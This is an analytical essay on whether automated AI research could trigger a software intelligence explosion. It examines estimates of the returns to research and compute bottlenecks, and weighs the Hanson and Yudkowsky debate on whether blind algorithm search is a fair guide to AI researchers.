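METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast covers a period when the company was also adding staff and chips, so we can't infer from it whether progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did all the research and the hardware stayed fixed. Researchers call that scenario a software intelligence explosion, and several have built economic models of it. Most of these models depend heavily on one number, r, which nobody has measured well.

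### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency and I the total research done so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when I doubles, so S is proportional to I^r. To double S, researchers have to multiply I by 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. If they do all the research, they work through it twice as fast, so

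next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) / 2 = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.4, each doubling needs 1.64 times as much research as the one before but takes about 0.82 times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 1.4, the doubling times never add up to more than 5.6 months, however many there are, so the formula gives infinite efficiency within half a year. But r would fall as software approached physical limits. With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, yet the first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take less than ten months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that a year of this slowing progress might roughly match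 a year of today's progress from software and hardware combined.

### How researchers estimate r

If efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. The research organisation Epoch AI used this idea to compare efficiency gains in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought collects its central estimates:

| Field | Estimate of r |
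|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

The vision estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Data are scarce, and according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, frequent measurements over time are rare in software research.

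Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate for language models. They measured research input by counting published papers on language processing and got an r of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. But paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that Transformers took from computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of progress, which they had to assume was constant.

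They also tried measuring input at a single company, OpenAI, from its spending on compute and its staff numbers. In logarithmic units per year, software efficiency grew by about 1.1, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. If compute counts for two thirds of research input, then

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Changing the measure of research input halved the estimate, taking it from above 1 to below 1. This method has a similar flaw, since OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company. Research input in universities has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

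### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate and adjust it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Prompting, fine-tuning and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
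| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The reported range for the result is 0.4 to 3.6. The upward adjustments nearly triple the original estimate, and the downward adjustments then reduce the new total by 70%. Most of these adjustments rely on judgement. For example, the first doubling is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

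Their model also allows for researchers getting in one another's way. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p, and the doubling time changes by a factor of

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but the acceleration is much weaker. With the central value of p = 0.3 and r = 1.4, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, instead of 0.82. With r = 1.2, the factor is 0.97.

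Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their forecast starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking at 30 times human speed, so it doesn't cover how likely that is or when it will happen.

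The 60% figure depends less on r than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They also attribute half of recent AI progress to software. An eightfold speedup sustained for a year, with no further acceleration, would give eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. If r stayed at 0.7, the same initial speedup would give only about two years of AI progress. Acceleration matters more for the ten-year forecast, which also requires that software have a lot of room to improve. Davidson and Houlden assume room for an improvement of between 10^6 and 10^16 times, and call this range a massive remaining uncertainty.

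### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on research labour L and compute K, research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but when it is below 1, a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

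If σ is one half, then ρ = −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Set both inputs to 1 today, so that output is also 1. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to zero and output rises only to 2. Unlimited research labour merely doubles the pace of research. Higher elasticities give higher ceilings:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
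|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson discusses an Epoch AI argument that uses an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research has a similar elasticity, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as it is today. A ceiling also rules out lasting acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find after research output has stopped growing.

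### Two answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and its rental price. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the slope σ in

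ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes and remove the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so they measured the useful input as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

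The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. The laboratories shifted their spending towards compute as it became cheaper, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But they also spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as frontier-scale experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labour.

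Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments and puts the same compute figures on both sides of the second equation, so it may partly determine the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first result is also fragile, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way.

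### Davidson's replies and the objections to them

Davidson thinks that AI research probably has an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore not hold back a software intelligence explosion until its later stages. Studies of manufacturing usually compare workplaces whose ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labour a thousandfold or more. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, companies reorganise production to use whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI systems might do this in days.

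Davidson also argues that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't apply to frontier-sized experiments. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also makes the largest training run twice as effective, so frontier-sized experiments get bigger and the same chips can't run any more of them.

Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so the number of possible frontier-sized experiments has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require such experiments. It is weaker evidence about whether progress would continue on fixed hardware, because total compute for experiments grew enormously over the same period.

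Even an elasticity of 1, the top of Davidson's range, may be too low. There is then no ceiling, but extra labour increases research output less than proportionally, and the condition for acceleration becomes

r × labour's share of research input > 1

Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, which brings all of their central estimates of r below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for scarce experimental compute, lowering their estimate from 4 to 3. Dividing the 4 by three would give 1.3 at that step and, after their remaining adjustments, a final value of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of past software progress came from growing compute. The size of the compute correction matters at least as much as whether the elasticity is slightly below 1.

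Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a separate problem with the standard models, which assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers need ways to avoid duplicating one another's work. If the methods for coordinating them improve too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In that case, an r above 1 would be necessary for indefinite acceleration but not sufficient.

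### Blind search as compute without labour

A software intelligence explosion would add research labour without adding compute, whereas blind search, once people have set it up, adds compute with hardly any research labour. In the constant-elasticity formula, increasing either input alone can raise output without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

On this reading, the record of blind search fits a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. AutoML-Zero tested trillions of candidates and mostly found techniques that people already knew. However, the results would look much the same if compute could replace labour well but good ideas soon became rare. In the best-of-N model, each extra trial adds less because of how candidates are distributed, regardless of who proposes them. Designing the search spaces also took an unknown amount of human labour.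 Finally, the formula assumes that substitution is equally easy in both directions, but thinking might replace experiments more easily than the reverse.

Searches guided by language models are more informative because they vary proposal quality. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, so better proposals can replace many trials. This supports Davidson, although AlphaEvolve also used longer evaluations.

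Someone still has to test each idea. In the search for attention layers by ASI-Evolve, 105 of 1,773 designs beat the baseline. A proposer that succeeded every time would find about 17 times as many such designs with the same number of tests. This factor of 17 is a rough example of a compute ceiling, and it falls between the ceilings for elasticities of 0.71 and 0.83. A better proposer could exceed it by finding larger improvements or designing smaller tests, so it isn't a limit on AI research in general. The same calculation would work for any search that records its success rate.

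Search has also worked much better on some parts of AI development, especially kernels, than on others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI improves only one, overall efficiency would at most double, even if that process came to need no compute.

### Fixed hardware and scale-dependent gains

Historical estimates of r may be too high for a world with fixed hardware, because many past innovations became more valuable as compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the growing scale of frontier training, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to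 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

This would roughly halve r. Davidson and Houlden had already multiplied their estimate by 9/16, using separate data on image classifiers, so the new figure supports their correction and no further one is needed. But it would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to just below 1, even before any allowance for scarce experimental compute.

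Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each new scale of compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, AI researchers who start work just after a large expansion of hardware might find many that nobody has looked for. Gains at 10^18 FLOP would then be a poor guide to what is possible at 10^27. But if hardware stayed fixed after that, the researchers would have only that one set of new algorithms to find.

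The search record is little help in estimating the size of this stock, because most searches used small proxy tasks, where a method that helps only at large scale looks useless. The searches do show that testing at several small sizes often fails to identify what works at full scale, which makes it harder to rely on Davidson's hope of replacing large experiments with small ones.

### What the 2026 data changed

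The newest calibration, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates progress in capability, which lets AI systems do more research tasks, from progress in efficiency, which lets them do each task with less compute. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. That percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't a probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out bottlenecks in compute for experiments and training, which would lower the percentage.

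The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The calibration assumes that research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms gives the r that each estimate would imply:

| Software progress per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
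|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.5 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 1.1 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, from published models | 1.3 |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.7 |

The range of plausible values is therefore about as wide as it was in 2025, and 1 is still well inside it. Researchers now have a clearer idea of which data they lack. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much compute AI companies use to run AI researchers. They also propose a threshold that companies could track. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the current figure is about 9% and rising, but this estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which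 people often misjudge.

Experiments on algorithm search can help estimate some of the parameters in these models, including how quickly returns fall within a given search space, the extent to which better proposals can replace trials, and how much running more trials at once helps. They can't provide an estimate of r for the whole field, because search produced little of the field's past progress and people kept inventing new search spaces. They also can't show how far software is from its limits.

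Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Si and colleagues have already run a search on nearly this task, with 80 ideas in each of ten rounds. Repeating it with 8 and 800 ideas per round would show how well the work can be divided. Repeating it with stronger and weaker models, and with more and less compute for tests, would give a direct estimate of the elasticity, at least for research on small models.

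## Whether blind search is a fair comparison for AI researchers

Much of the evidence about algorithm search comes from blind search, whereas an AI system that does research can read the literature, form a hypothesis and design an experiment to test it. The older results are evidence about such a system only to the extent that their causes still apply to it.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases used to predict a new one. Psychologists call this way of predicting the outside view. For example, experiments suggest that a good way to predict when you will finish your Christmas shopping is to look at when you finished last year. People who picture the details of this year's plan tend to guess too early. The outside view works well for shopping because one Christmas is much like another.

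It is less clear whether to compare AI researchers with earlier automated searches or with human researchers. Comparing them with the searches would lead us to expect modest gains that often disappear at full scale. But human researchers developed the Transformer and nearly every other method behind today's language models, so if they are the better comparison, the search experiments are hardly relevant.

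In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". To predict the effects of superhuman AI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power. The economist Robin Hanson compared superhuman AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. An online commenter compared it to past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Yudkowsky argues that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones for any of the comparisons to work well.

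### Hanson's case for caution

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI on a shared blog in 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. They disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), Hanson writes that the answer depends on whether powerful insights about thinking in general remain undiscovered. He gives several reasons to think such insights are rare. Researchers who study innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers usually see new architectures as rearrangements of earlier ones. And most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

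Hanson also cites Eurisko, the self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired. Its creator, Lenat, concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. If so, rewriting its own procedures could not have taken Eurisko much further. According to AI Impacts, a research organisation, Hanson thinks intelligence depends on having many tools, most of them fairly specific. Improving one tool would then do little for the others.

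Algorithm search has mostly produced the kind of progress Hanson would expect, such as faster kernels or slightly better activation functions. But the history of AI since 2011 supports his argument less well. Lenat's later project, Cyc, has 25 million hand-built axioms, according to a company figure cited in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Lenat was right that knowledge matters, but language models acquired far more usable knowledge by applying a general learning method to text.

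Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress came in small steps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes, as Hanson would. Based on their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The experiments are more direct evidence, though they rely on a very long extrapolation.

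Even if Hanson is right about small steps, feedback could be strong, because thousands of small improvements can add up quickly if AI systems find them fast enough. Hanson himself wrote in 2008 that the next jump in growth might leave the world economy doubling every week to month, though he doubted that a single project would race ahead.

### Yudkowsky's case for discounting the record

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and have just noticed the first humans. The sceptic knows that evolution takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, and sees no reason why brains should be much faster. The believer guesses that brains might one day design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years. The sceptic finds this guess absurd, though it is far too cautious. The sceptic's data about evolution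 are good, but brains design things by a different process.

The believer's explanation is abstraction, which lets a brain test a few designs and learn about others it has not tested. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with creatures that evolve arithmetic. They first evolve a way to add 5 to things, then a way to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on until they have a special case for nearly every situation they meet. They never evolve general addition, because by then it would bring no advantage. A person who understands addition can solve all these problems at once. Yudkowsky defines an insight as knowledge that reduces the work of solving a whole range of problems.

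Programmers can work much faster than evolution. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

Cao and Yang offer a definition that would make a similar idea measurable. Suppose a search can use a new concept, such as a reusable function, to write shorter solutions to a family of problems. The concept is worth having if

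length of the concept + total length of the new solutions < total length of the old solutions

For example, a 60-line function that shortens each program from 100 lines to 90 is worth having for 20 programs, because the total falls from 2,000 lines to 1,860, but not for five, because the total rises from 500 to 510. Cao and Yang also require the concept to let the search solve some problem that it could not solve before with the same budget. A system called DreamCoder already turns recurring pieces of its programs into reusable functions, but only for a fixed set of tasks with an evaluator that people supply. AutoML-Zero had no library of reusable functions, so each search began with the same 65 basic operations.

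Yudkowsky's more general argument comes from economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off no longer held. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should model the causes behind such patterns. Measurements of blind search could fail in the same way. In the best-of-N model, the candidates' average quality and spread both depend on the proposer, so results from random edits may not apply to a system that understands what it is editing.

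This is a good reason to discount the old measurements, but not a reason to expect an explosion. A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* objected that the dialogue shows that such a change is possible but not that it is probable, and Yudkowsky agreed that the analogy proves nothing. He also concedes that detailed causal models are hard to fit to limited data.

He made one prediction that researchers can partly check. According to a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that improves other processes should either stall or take off when it works on itself, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace. The self-rewriting programs of 2026 mostly levelled off, which fits the prediction. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits neither outcome, but this is not a clean test of the prediction because people still do much of the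 work there.

### The case for early support

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* draws a more optimistic conclusion from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first. But as computers became cheaper, general methods based on search and learning overtook these systems in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. On this view, weak results from early algorithm search are unsurprising, and more compute should eventually produce stronger ones.

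Jeff Clune, another computer scientist, applied the same idea to AI research in a 2019 paper on what he called AI-generating algorithms. He proposed automating the design of network architectures, learning algorithms and the environments in which systems learn. He argued that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones, as had already happened with image features, and that such a process can produce general intelligence because evolution did. DiscoRL is the best support for this so far, because its rule improved as the number and variety of its training environments grew.

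However, most of Sutton's examples concern the inner loop, where a system learns to recognise speech or play Go. In the outer loop, where people design the learning method, hand-designed methods such as Muon and the Transformer have usually beaten automated search. Compute does not explain all of the progress in chess either. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. People had improved the search itself, although Deep Blue's operation count probably leaves out its special chess chips. Sutton and Clune may still be right in the long run, but we can't tell from either argument when automated search should win.

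Chalmers's 2010 argument requires less. He asked whether people will create human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Having children is not, because parents cannot produce a genius by getting better at it. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original.

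Algorithm search meets this requirement quite well. AlphaEvolve extended FunSearch and needed far fewer samples. But an intelligence explosion takes many such steps. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that Good's argument implicitly assumes that each machine can design a better one. People made the improvements that turned FunSearch into AlphaEvolve, and one successful extension does not guarantee that the next will be as easy.

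### Comparing the three kinds of search

| Feature | Blind search | Language-model-guided search | Human research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of proposals | Random choices from a menu | Published ideas, earlier programs and reasoning | Theory, published ideas and experience |
| Diagnosis of failures | None | Can use errors and logs, but unreliably | Can run experiments to find the cause |
| Lessons for new problems | Only what people carry over | Stored notes, or further training | Memory, teaching and publications |
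| Choice of question | People | Mostly people, though agents sometimes reframe a task | Researchers and funders |
| Reliance on the evaluator | Complete | Nearly complete | Partial, since people can reject a suspicious score |
| Trials needed | Up to trillions | Often hundreds to thousands | Usually few, but often large |

Human researchers understand much of what they propose, but they still have to test it. Most of the Transformer modifications that people invented did not transfer, for example, and Muon's advantage shrank as models grew. Noisy scores, unreliable proxy tasks and slow confirming runs therefore limit research even when it isn't blind, and we should expect AI researchers to face them too.

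Other lessons from automated search don't apply when the system proposing candidates has relevant knowledge. AutoML-Zero's figure of one good program in 10^7 is for random programs, so it tells us little about how often a system that has read the literature would write a good one. Architecture search did about as well as random search within spaces that people had defined, but that result is also a poor guide to how a system would do if it could search outside them.

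It is harder to tell whether diminishing returns are specific to blind search. Blind search runs out of easy finds in a fixed space, while a researcher can open a new one. But the growing compute behind the innovations in Barnett's catalogue suggests that human research has become more demanding too. An AI researcher would probably face some of the same difficulty, even if it had better ideas.

### Tuning and recombination

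AI systems often adjust methods without redesigning them, though they should do both if understanding makes them fundamentally different from earlier searches. In AI4AI-Bench, more than half of the submissions that changed anything changed only how training was run. Cao and Yang cite analyses showing that language models' research ideas are narrow and mostly combine existing ones, more so than human ideas do. They call this the vocabulary gap, meaning that current systems search well with the concepts they have but rarely invent new ones.

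This evidence weakens the claim that language models break sharply from blind search, but it does not make the two equivalent. People also tune and recombine existing methods, and many useful innovations are combinations, such as SwiGLU, which joined an existing activation function to an existing form of gating. Agents in AI4AI-Bench also changed the learning procedure far more often when they reasoned for longer, an effect that random mutation cannot produce because it involves no reasoning.

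### What the mathematical discoveries show

The best evidence that AI systems have moved beyond earlier searches comes from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. One is an OpenAI system's proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Another is a proposed AI-generated proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speedups. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic problems.

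Blind search could not have produced these results. Even if a proof had only 100 steps, with ten choices at each step, there would be 10^100 sequences to try, and an incomplete proof usually earns no partial score to guide the search. These systems also answered questions that people had failed to answer, while AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered known techniques. Their results are evidence against the argument, based on the older record, that machines can only refine known ideas.

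These mathematical results are weaker evidence about a feedback loop in AI research, because mathematics lacks most of the obstacles that AI research faces besides finding good ideas. Lean either accepts or rejects a formal proof, so the result has no random noise. A correct proof remains correct on a larger computer. Checking it takes very little compute compared with training a large model. Cao and Yang observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is formal, automatic and takes few resources. Many other items on Genewein and colleagues' list also fit that description. For example, AI agents found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and an agent can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

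The mathematical results suggest that poor proposals will limit AI researchers much less than they limited earlier searches. The results give little reason to expect testing to be less of a limit. People also chose these problems, and mathematicians had already stated most of them precisely. A researcher trying to improve training often has to first decide what to measure, and a new concept can be valuable in ways that no existing test would detect.

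An experiment could show how much the difference in testing matters. The same AI system would work on two sets of training problems that human experts consider equally open, one that small runs can settle and one that requires large runs. If the system did about equally well on both, slow and noisy tests would be a smaller obstacle than the search record suggests. AI systems might also need fewer tests if they could prove mathematically which training methods will work at scale, though current theory can seldom predict this.

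### How far the record should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these judgements. Suppose you start with a 50% belief that feedback is strong, meaning that AI-driven progress would keep accelerating. Modest results from algorithm search were quite likely in either case, because early searches would be weak even in a world heading for an explosion. Say that the record was 60% likely given strong feedback and 80% likely given weak feedback. Your new belief in strong feedback is

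(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

These numbers are only illustrative. Someone more impressed that random edits found gradient-based learning might reverse them, which would raise the belief to 57%.

To allow for doubts about the comparison, you can raise the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.6/0.8, to a power w between 0 and 1. At w = 1, blind search is a fully fair comparison, and at w = 0 it is irrelevant. The last column shows the result if the record were much less likely given strong feedback.

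| Relevance w | Belief if the record was 60% or 80% likely | Belief if the record was 20% or 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 41% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

With the milder likelihoods, the argument about reference classes changes the answer by only seven percentage points. It matters much more to someone who thinks strong feedback would have produced clear signs by now.

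Repeating the update for every disappointing study would count some evidence more than once, because many of the studies share search spaces, image collections and even researchers. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, would reduce a 50% belief to about 5%, but ten of these studies should reduce it by less because they partly repeat the same evidence.

The feature comparison suggests weighting the lessons differently. Suppose the difficulties of testing contribute a ratio of 0.85 and apply fully to AI researchers, while the poor proposals contribute the remaining 0.88 and get a weight of only 0.2. The combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.88^0.2, or about 0.83, which lowers the belief from 50% to 45%. The mathematical discoveries would bring it back to 50% if they were only about 21% more likely given strong feedback than given weak feedback.
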